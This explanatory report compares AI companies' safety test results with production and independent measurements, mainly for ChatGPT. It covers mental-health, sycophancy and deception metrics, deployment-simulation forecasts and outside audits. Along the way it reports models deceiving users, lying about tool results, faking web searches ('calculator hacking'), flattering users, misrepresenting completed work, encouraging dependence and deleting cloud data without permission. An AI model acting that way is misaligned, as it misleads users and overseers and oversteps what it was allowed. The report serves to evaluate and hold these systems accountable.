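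OpenAI first ran automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, on the new model and the 15 August version. The share of replies that complied with its guidelines rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Failures therefore fell by about 90%, 61% and 95%, respectively. In production traffic, OpenAI estimated that poor responses fell by 65%, 65% and 80%. The share of the improvement retained in production, calculated by dividing the production reduction by the test reduction, is 0.72, 1.07 and 0.84.

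Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They judged that the new model gave 39%, 52% and 42% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. OpenAI published no clinicians' ratings of the August version of GPT-5, so nobody can put these results on the same baseline as the other two.

The tests include different conversations from production because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly. This selection gives the old model an unusually low score and leaves a lot of room for improvement. The effect should be strongest for psychosis and emotional reliance, where the tests were new and the old model did worst. Those are the two areas where the production gain was smaller than the test gain. On two self-harm tests that predated the update, failures fell by only 47% and 44%, which would put the retained share for self-harm at 1.4 or 1.5.

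The clinicians' lower figures must have another cause, because they too were rating difficult conversations. Apart from the different baseline, the clinicians' frequent disagreement about what a good reply was may also have lowered them, since such disagreement could hide a good part of a real improvement. Any two clinicians reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. If every rater makes independent mistakes at the same rate, agreement of 74% implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time. If the true share of bad replies fell by 80%, from 50% to 10%, such raters would report a fall of about 55%, from 50% to about 22%.

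In the production figures, false alarms may outnumber real cases of psychosis or mania, because OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of either. The figures also reflect changes other than the new model. OpenAI attributes the fall in poor self-harm responses to both the new model and additional safeguards, and around the same time it had begun to redirect sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Unlike an A/B test, a comparison of traffic before and after a date cannot separate the effects of these changes.

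When OpenAI repeated the tests, the proportional reduction in failures between the August and October models was stable for psychosis and emotional reliance but not for self-harm. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) gave the August model a compliance score of 69% for emotional reliance, up from 51% in the October publication, but the reduction in failures was still about 95%. For psychosis and mania, the reduction changed only from 90% to 93%. On the two older self-harm tests, it changed from 47% to zero and from 44% to 60%, so the retained share is much less certain for self-harm than for the other two categories. The update also slightly raised the hallucination rate on a quiz of short factual questions, from 49% to 52%.

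### When the test worsens and live use does not

The GPT-5.1 addendum also reports both test scores and early A/B results for the same three areas. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, failures on the emotional reliance test rose from 18.8% to 21.5%, yet live users received fewer undesired replies than from GPT-5 Thinking. This was the only live result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. For the faster GPT-5.1 Instant, failures on the mental health test rose from 5.6% to 11.7% compared with the October model, while the live results leaned slightly towards an improvement. In other cases the test and live results agreed, with emotional reliance getting worse for GPT-5.1 Instant and mental health getting better for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

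OpenAI's explanation is that its offline tests come close to a worst case. They typically use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already misbehaved, and the new model has to recover. Few live conversations are like that. The A/B trials were too small to measure such rare failures precisely.

Simulated and online results disagreed again in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the updated GPT-5.6 Sol failed on self-harm in 9.9% of replies to simulated users, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its online experiments and said it would investigate the disparity.

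An experiment with live users can easily miss a moderate increase in rare failures. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. If the old model answered 5% of those badly, it would give about 25 bad replies in a trial with a million messages for each version. An increase to 75 with the new model would be obvious, but an increase to 37 or 38 could well be chance. OpenAI didn't publish the size of its August trial, so its result could mean that the test exaggerated a problem or that the problem was too small for the trial to detect.

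### The measurements side by side

The table includes changes for which OpenAI reported both an improvement on a test and a figure from live, representative or simulated traffic. It leaves out AbstentionBench, the factual quiz and the older self-harm tests. It also leaves out cases in which the test result got worse, because a retained share has no clear meaning there.

| Change | Fall on the test | Fall in traffic | Kind of traffic | Retained share |
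|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sycophancy, free users | 64% | 69% | Early A/B test | 1.08 |
| GPT-5, sycophancy, paying users | 64% | 75% | Early A/B test | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, deception | 64% to 90% | 56% | Representative conversations, near-final model | 0.63 to 0.88 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, false claims | Over 80% | 65% | Representative prompts | 0.81 or less |
| October 2025 update, psychosis and mania | 90% | 65% | Production | 0.72 |
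| October 2025 update, self-harm | 61% | 65% | Production | 1.07 |
| October 2025 update, emotional reliance | 95% | 80% | Production | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, deception | 54% | 79% | A/B test before release | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, cyber rule violations | 90% | 75% | Production traffic data | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Astra, agent misbehaviour | 63% to 100% | 53% | Simulated staff coding tasks | 0.53 to 0.85 |

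Every fix kept at least about half of its effect. Gains held up best on tests that came from real conversations or closely resembled them, with retained shares from 0.72 to 1.46. For artificial tests, such as impossible coding tasks and synthetic cyber prompts, the range is 0.53 to 0.88. This pattern would fit if tests predict production better when they resemble it more. But the more realistic tests are also the ones that OpenAI compared with live users, so the difference could come from the kind of traffic instead. All ten rows also come from one company, and several describe the same model.

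### Gains without a production figure

Developers publish only test results for many of the improvements they announce. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to detect risk that builds up gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training and a system of short safety summaries, which carry relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no figures from production.

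OpenAI also did not give the starting levels, so even the size of the test gain is uncertain. A 50% improvement could be a rise in safe responses from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters of the failures, or from 40% to 60%, which removes only a third. The tests were probably harder than those of October 2025, because OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations then, and a score that high cannot rise by 50%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, so the change doesn't seem to have made everyday conversations worse.

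Anthropic has published a sycophancy rate from real traffic, but no later rate to compare it with. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back when necessary, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, where Claude might agree that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" someone after hearing only one side. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for roughly a third of the sycophantic ones.

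Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. That difference explains very little of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. If pushback raised sycophancy from 9% to 18% everywhere, six more percentage points of pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point. Something else must matter more, perhaps the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions.

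Anthropic used these findings in training. It identified the ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote synthetic relationship scenarios based on them. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and a second copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles.

To test the result, Anthropic used real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. This makes sycophancy harder to avoid, because Claude tends to stay consistent with its previous replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and less often across personal guidance as a whole.

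Anthropic gives no sycophancy rate for Opus 4.7 in ordinary traffic, so it is unknown how much of the improvement carried over. If all of it did, about 12% or 13% of relationship conversations in a new random sample should contain sycophancy, provided that the 25% came mostly from models like Opus 4.6. The actual reduction may be smaller, because the test consists entirely of conversations in which earlier models had failed. Anthropic also says that it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data, because many things change between models.

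The estimates for representative traffic in OpenAI's 2026 system cards are forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts from a deployment simulation that GPT-5.6 Sol will give about 40% fewer disallowed mental health responses than GPT-5.5 and about 40% more disallowed sexual content. The company used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, so with ten categories about one false signal would be expected by chance. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against production, because it had since changed the simulation. Those forecasts, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), were that GPT-5.5 would do better than GPT-5.4 in some categories of deception and worse in others. Williams and colleagues do compare forecasts with production rates, category by category, in a separate study of earlier releases.

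### Selective publication and self-grading

The favourable figures in the table come from OpenAI, which has an interest in publishing them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum frustrating because it gives almost no detail about what its main set of tests contains. *ChatGPT*, an article in the London newspaper City AM, criticises the October 2025 figures for relying on OpenAI's internal definitions of desirable behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, criticised Anthropic too, writing that most of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision.

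Self-grading distorts a retained share less than the scores it is calculated from. If a grader misses half of all bad replies both on the test and in production, the proportional fall in each setting stays the same, and so does the ratio between them. A definition that leaves out some kind of harm is a more serious problem, because both measurements will miss that harm. A fix could have a retained share of 1 for the behaviour that OpenAI counts while users are harmed by behaviour that it doesn't count.

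Selective publication distorts the record more directly. Suppose a developer ships twenty fixes, of which ten hold completely and ten lose all their effect. If it publishes production figures for eight that held and two that failed, readers will see an 80% success rate when the real rate is 50%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of its fixes have unpublished production figures.

OpenAI does publish bad results, including GPT-5.2's failures on missing images, the worse self-harm score of August 2026 and several other regressions. But nearly all of these are test results, and clearly unfavourable figures from live traffic are much rarer. OpenAI published the worst of these, a 7.7% deception rate for GPT-5.1, only when it had a better model for comparison. The company wrote in November 2025 that it continues to measure mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm after launch, more precisely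 than the early A/B tests allow. Publishing those measurements regularly, whatever they showed, would answer most of this objection.

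## A forecasting study across three GPT-5 releases

One OpenAI study largely avoids selective publication, because its list of behaviours doesn't depend on the results. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour from GPT-5 through three later releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and reported those that got worse as well as those that improved. They wanted to test a forecasting method called deployment simulation, but they also published both test scores and production rates for nine of the behaviours, which is enough to work out how much of each test improvement reached users.

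### From old conversations to a forecast

In deployment simulation, an unreleased model writes the next reply in each of a random sample of past conversations. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, for example, OpenAI had it answer messages that people had originally sent to GPT-5.2. Only that reply is new, so the simulation can't show how the user would have reacted to it. The researchers tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

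An automated audit then searches the new replies for previously untracked kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI adds any new kinds to the list and finalises the grader's instructions for every category. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the new replies, and the share with a given label is the forecast rate for that category. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real replies from the new model and compares the two rates.

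The list has 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine other behaviours, most of them forms of deception. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. All four models were the Thinking versions. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome only for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the simulation would have predicted.

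### How good the forecasts were

Nine categories also have scores on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Over three releases, this gives 27 category-release pairs. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Across all 27 pairs, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

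Extremism accounts for half of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change all three times, while the production rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven, so the simulation's advantage is much smaller.

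It is harder to beat the assumption that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had publicly registered the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would be more accurate than simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The data did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast *p* against the observed count, *K* bad replies out of *N*, with

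$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl(K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr),$$

which is larger the less probable the forecast made that count. Common behaviours have the most influence on this score. The simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth. That one error cost more than the whole of the simulation's deficit. Its biggest success was to predict that lying about tools would triple, which it did.

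Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but any sensible forecast would correlate well because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a fix that cut a behaviour by a third could easily look like no change.

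The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it registered new forecasts from a more realistic simulation on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, it found two mistakes in its inputs, one that had made Challenging Prompts seem less accurate and one that had done the same to the no-change forecast. Correcting them weakened the case for the simulation, so there is little reason to suspect that the team adjusted the numbers in its own favour. The p-value for the comparison with Challenging Prompts was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the last figure as confirmation. OpenAI's pre-release forecasts did not significantly beat either Challenging Prompts or the no-change forecast.

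### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, an 85% fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The actual rate was 35.2, which is 21 times the forecast.

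Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit for new problems works. When the researchers retrospectively simulated GPT-5.1's release, they concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before any user saw it. They consider this evidence limited because it comes from one fairly common behaviour. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour.

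To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer past messages from its own users. A perfect simulation would reproduce the production rates, so any difference must come from the simulated environment, such as a search tool that responds differently. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users. The model and the environment were the same, so this difference reflects a change in the conversations. For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfectly simulated environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which it has since addressed.

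### Ten test improvements followed into production

Williams and colleagues don't calculate retained shares, but readers can do so from the published rates. The failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose in 14 of the 27 pairs, stayed at zero in three and fell in ten. The table shows those ten.

| New model | Category | Test failures | Production rate per 100,000 turns | Test change | Production change | Retained share |
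|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 | −87% | −53% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% to 7.7% | 23.6 to 13.2 | −53% | −44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 | −41% | +67% | −1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% to 0.9% | 9.4 to 7.2 | −90% | −23% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% to 2.1% | 19.7 to 24.9 | −49% | +26% | −0.54 |
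| GPT-5.2 | Harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% | 70.4 to 56.0 | −35% | −20% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2 | Self-harm | 7.2% to 4.7% | 5.5 to 5.0 | −35% | −9% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | Violence | 14.5% to 9.1% | 11.3 to 11.4 | −37% | +1% | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 | −72% | −26% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 | −100% | −14% | 0.14 |

The production rate fell in seven of the ten cases. In all ten, production improved less than the test did, and the median retained share was about 0.26. The eight GPT-5.2 rows look worse when combined. Their average failure rate on the test fell by 52%, but flagged replies in production fell by only 3%, from 231 to 224 per 100,000 turns (counting a reply twice if it breaks two rules). Without sexual content, the production total fell by 24%.

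The eight categories in the table have a median retained share of 0.26, much lower than the figures OpenAI chose to announce. For the same step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, its published results imply retained shares of 1.46 for deception and 0.83 for breaches of its cybersecurity rules. Selective publication could explain the difference. But OpenAI hasn't said which of the eight categories it was trying to improve, so some of these changes may be side effects of other work, and deliberate improvements might hold up better.

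### How much of the shortfall could be chance

In a sample of 200,000 conversations, GPT-5.1's self-harm rate corresponds to about 11 bad replies and GPT-5.2's to about 10. These counts are so small that the true change could be anything from a 60% fall to a doubling.

Only three of the ten production changes clearly exceed what chance would produce:

- Hateful replies fell from about 76 to 36.
- Replies that helped with non-violent wrongdoing fell from about 47 to 26.
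- Replies with disallowed sexual content rose from about 106 to 177.

The fall in harassment, from about 141 to 112, is borderline. Only the changes in hate and sexual content would pass a stricter test that corrects for examining ten changes.

The real samples may have been larger than stated. The study reports GPT-5's rate for extremism as 0.1 per 100,000, but a single case in 200,000 turns would be 0.5 per 100,000. If the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 samples were four or five times larger, the changes in harassment and violent wrongdoing would also exceed chance, but the other five changes still would not.

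Chance could therefore explain most of the individual shortfalls, but it is a weaker explanation for why all ten categories fell short. If the gains had carried over in full, production should have improved more than the test in about half the categories. The probability of ten shortfalls would then be roughly one in a thousand if the categories were independent. The real probability is higher because eight of them share a release and the same two samples of conversations.

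The test scores are also noisy. The violence scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are consistent with a test set of 55 prompts. If that was the size, the 37% improvement was a drop from eight failures to five. OpenAI also built the test from prompts that earlier models had failed, which tends to exaggerate later improvement.

Grader errors could also explain part of the loss. If the grader wrongly flagged 10 of every 100,000 harmless replies as hateful, the real production rate would have fallen from about 28 to 8, or by 72%. The retained share for hate would then be 0.83 rather than 0.61.

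The result also depends on the version of the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes new scores for the same older models, and some differ greatly from the originals. GPT-5.1's failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing, for example, was revised from 16.3% to 1.0%. With the new scores, 12 pairs count as test improvements, and the median retained share drops to about 0.16. In 11 of the 12, the failure rate improved less in production than on the test. The exception is non-violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.2, which fell by 30% on the test and 44% in production. For hate in GPT-5.4, the test result worsened under the original scores but improved by 22% under the new ones, while the production rate more than doubled.

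When results on Challenging Prompts got worse, the change carried over to production about as weakly as improvements did. Across those 14 pairs, the median ratio of production change to test change was about 0.30, close to the 0.26 for improvements, and in five of them the production rate fell. Lab gains therefore don't look especially fragile, and the test seems to exaggerate change in both directions. Its results are still somewhat informative about production, where the rate fell in seven of the ten cases in which the test improved, compared with six of the other 17.

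### When the conversations change

A production rate depends on what users ask for as well as on how the model answers. Sexual content is the worst reversal in the table, but the simulation suggests that GPT-5.2 did not cause it. On GPT-5.1's conversations, the simulated rate fell 33%, from 56.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 37.8 for GPT-5.2, which is not far from the 41% fall on Challenging Prompts. The simulation for the next release started from GPT-5.2's own conversations, and GPT-5.2's rate there was 100.3. The same model apparently gave disallowed replies at nearly three times the rate when the conversations were different.

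Violent wrongdoing shows the same pattern. On GPT-5.1's conversations, the simulated rate fell from 14.8 for GPT-5.1 to 6.2 for GPT-5.2, but on GPT-5.2's own conversations it was 26.2. Changes to the simulation between the two runs might explain part of the jumps in both categories. Apart from that, GPT-5.2 was stricter than GPT-5.1 in both, but its users' conversations became riskier, which more than cancelled the gain.

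The simulation predicted an improvement in all ten pairs in the table, and in five of them production improved by more than predicted. Dividing each production fall by the simulated fall, instead of the fall on Challenging Prompts, gives a median of 0.72. For all 16 pairs in which the simulation predicted a fall, the median is about 0.95. Individual results are scattered too widely to say much about any one behaviour. But unlike the test built from past failures, forecasts from randomly chosen conversations did not consistently overstate improvement, which supports the idea that much of the apparent loss comes from how developers choose test prompts.

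Rates also drift while the model stays the same. For the median category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a single deployment than between successive deployments. The change of model mattered more only in the categories with the largest swings. Updates to the system prompt and seasonal changes in how people use ChatGPT may cause some of the drift. Five of the seven falls in production rates in the table are 26% or smaller, and a different choice of weeks might have enlarged or erased them.

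### What OpenAI expected of GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published on 5 March 2026, included pilot simulation forecasts of lower rates than GPT-5.2's for eight of 11 kinds of disallowed content. Of the production rates that Williams and colleagues later reported, seven of the 11 moved in the opposite direction from the forecast. OpenAI had also expected real rates to be lower than its forecasts because other safeguards would stop some bad replies, but the measured rate was higher than forecast in ten of the 11 categories.

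These forecasts compared a simulated GPT-5.4 with the real GPT-5.2, so any bias in the simulation looked like a difference between the models. OpenAI corrected this design flaw in its system card for GPT-5.6 by comparing one simulation with another, which should cancel much of the bias.

Emotional reliance, meaning here that the chatbot encourages a harmful dependence on itself, is the clearest reversal in the study. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 in long conversations with simulated users who tried to provoke this behaviour, and the share of replies that broke its rules fell from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 1.5% for GPT-5.4. The system card's simulation also predicted a fall, from 16.2 to 9.6 per 100,000 turns. In production, the rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1. That is about 225 cases in the GPT-5.4 sample, far too many for the rise to be chance. The revised April simulation forecast a rate of only 10.6.

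The retained share is about −2.3 when measured against the test with simulated users. However, that test scores every reply in a long conversation designed to go wrong, while the production grader scores a single reply in an ordinary conversation. GPT-5.4 may therefore have become better at the hardest cases while failing more often in everyday ones. The problem was still rare, at about one turn in 3,000.

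Lying about tools (misstating or inventing tool results) rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns. OpenAI had presented its deception forecasts as a chart and concluded that "very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour were unlikely. It is debatable whether a tripling to 0.2% of turns counts as very significant. The April version of the simulation predicted 198, so the method could detect the change.

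Fabricated facts rose less, from 268 to 322. This category is narrower than hallucination because it covers only statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they are not. OpenAI later warned that its removal of identifying details from conversations may cause false positives in this category, so the rise is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 became less truthful.

### Forecasts from public conversations

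Outsiders can make similar forecasts from the public WildChat conversations, though less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll ran five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, on about 100,000 of these conversations. For the three most recent models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent ChatGPT traffic.

An outsider checking whether an improvement held mostly needs to know which of two models behaves better in production. Comparing the models' replies to WildChat conversations identified the better one about 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This method was better at revealing a conspicuous new fault. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in its replies at about the rate seen in deployment, even though the conversations were much older than the model.

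The forecasts were worst for behaviours in agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, and the forecast errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. An outside auditor with only this collection would therefore have trouble checking whether coding agents' behaviour had improved.

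Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where grading depends on how uncertain the model actually was.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 review the models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and flag anything it considered misaligned, without giving it a fixed list of faults. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which uses invented conversations to try to provoke serious misconduct such as deception or undermining human oversight. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

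That is surprising for a method based on mundane chats. A model's conduct in ordinary conversations may reflect a general tendency that also governs its behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as hallucination or complying too readily, in which case a better score is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour than it appears. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Part of the agreement may also arise because newer models generally scored better on both measures, and any two measures that improve with each release will rank models in a similar order.

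### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI never checked its GPT-5.5 forecasts against production, but it tested the simulation's realism by having GPT-5.5 answer past messages from its own users. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and some errors were too large to be noise. OpenAI also saw no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, but an earlier version of the simulation had missed about 95% of that behaviour, so the result is reassuring only if the fixes to the simulation worked.

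One later forecast predicted a deterioration and held up when checked against real use. OpenAI simulated how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as a coding agent for its own staff. It predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When OpenAI monitored its employees' use of Sol, it found increases similar in size to those it had forecast.

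Such simulations need a substitute for the tools an agent uses, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do damage. Williams and colleagues used a second model to generate the tools' responses, and tested how realistic the results were on sessions drawn from about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. They showed a third model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

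All of these sessions came from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool use in GPT-6 Astra's external deployment. If it published rates from that monitoring, outsiders could check whether Astra's gains on agent tests held up in customer use.

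## Independent tests of released products

Outsiders can't see how often a released product misbehaves in ordinary use, so they write their own prompts, send them to the product and count the bad answers. Sending the same prompts to a later version gives them a before-and-after comparison in which the developer chose neither the test nor the grader. For ChatGPT, several of these comparisons had worse results than OpenAI's own, and some found a decline where OpenAI had reported an improvement.

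### Self-harm, eating disorders and drugs

Two months after OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had presented as safer than GPT-4o, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that the new model gave harmful answers more often. The Center, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%), according to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

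That gap could easily be chance. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, equally safe models would differ by at least this much about one time in six. But both models answered the same prompts, so it is better to compare only the prompts on which their verdicts differed. The published totals are consistent with 25 such prompts, 18 that only GPT-5 failed and 7 that only GPT-4o failed, which would make the difference statistically significant. They are also consistent with 51 such prompts, split 31 to 20, in which case the difference would not be significant.

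An earlier result from the same group adds to the doubt. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend*, published in August 2025, researchers judged 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT responses (also 53%) harmful. A footnote in the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* identifies the model as GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore gave harmful responses 43% of the time in one of the group's tests and 53% in another, a gap as wide as the one between the two models.

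CCDH found a much larger difference in how the models ended their answers, one that chance can't explain. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%. But in the August test, 297 of GPT-4o's harmful responses contained follow-up suggestions, so the rate across all 1,200 responses was at least about 25%. This measure therefore also seems to depend on the set-up or the definition.

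OpenAI and CCDH also disagree about what makes an answer harmful. Earlier training had aimed for either full compliance or refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that its safety rules allow, a method called safe-completion. According to OpenAI's paper on the method, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), this improved safety and made the remaining failures less severe. CCDH argues that safe-completion is worse than refusal at preventing unsafe answers, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

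The two positions are compatible. Suppose an expert rates the severity of each harmful answer from 1 to 3. A model that gives 43 harmful answers, all rated 3, has a total severity of 129, while a model that gives 53, all rated 2, has a total of 106. The second model is worse by a count like CCDH's but better by total severity.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect changes it made to ChatGPT in early October, including an updated model that OpenAI estimated cut poor responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%. It also said that CCDH had accessed GPT-5 through the API, without ChatGPT's extra safeguards. One of these safeguards could route a sensitive message to a different model, according to a post by ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, that Willison reproduced. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) treats the API and the chat window as separate systems for this reason,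 and measures the difference between them.

CCDH's next test met most of these objections. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes four ChatGPT accounts in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada, all with birth dates that made the user 13. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 41% of 120 initial prompts. If the prompts were comparable with those of 2025, that rate is 22% lower than GPT-5's, and chance would produce a change this large about one time in 14. The interface, the user's age and the model had all changed between the tests, so nobody can attribute the fall to a particular fix.

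The researchers then disguised the requests that had received harmless answers, for example as homework, and the harmful share rose to 82%. Part of that rise may come from asking twice, because retrying only those requests could only raise the total. If every request had a 41% chance of a harmful answer each time, retrying those requests without any disguise would bring the total to 65%. Real requests vary, so the effect was probably smaller.

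### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of prompts, classifiers and settings that ChatGPT applies to users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media, which had rated ChatGPT high risk in October 2025, had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts, and it reran the same prompts after the launch.

According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts should get a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, contained each kind of help.

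| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offers a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Uses urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall in replies with any resource is small enough to be chance, but the other four changes are too large for that. ChatGPT referred teenagers to an adult more often and to a hotline less often. The changes also varied widely by topic. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share that offered any resource stayed at 88%.

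A single score for crisis referrals would not show most of this, nor would it show unnecessary referrals. ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that the psychiatrists thought needed none. Clinicians judged much of the advice after the launch to be sound, and in some areas better than before. The replies were about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth, which may make them harder for a 13-year-old to follow.

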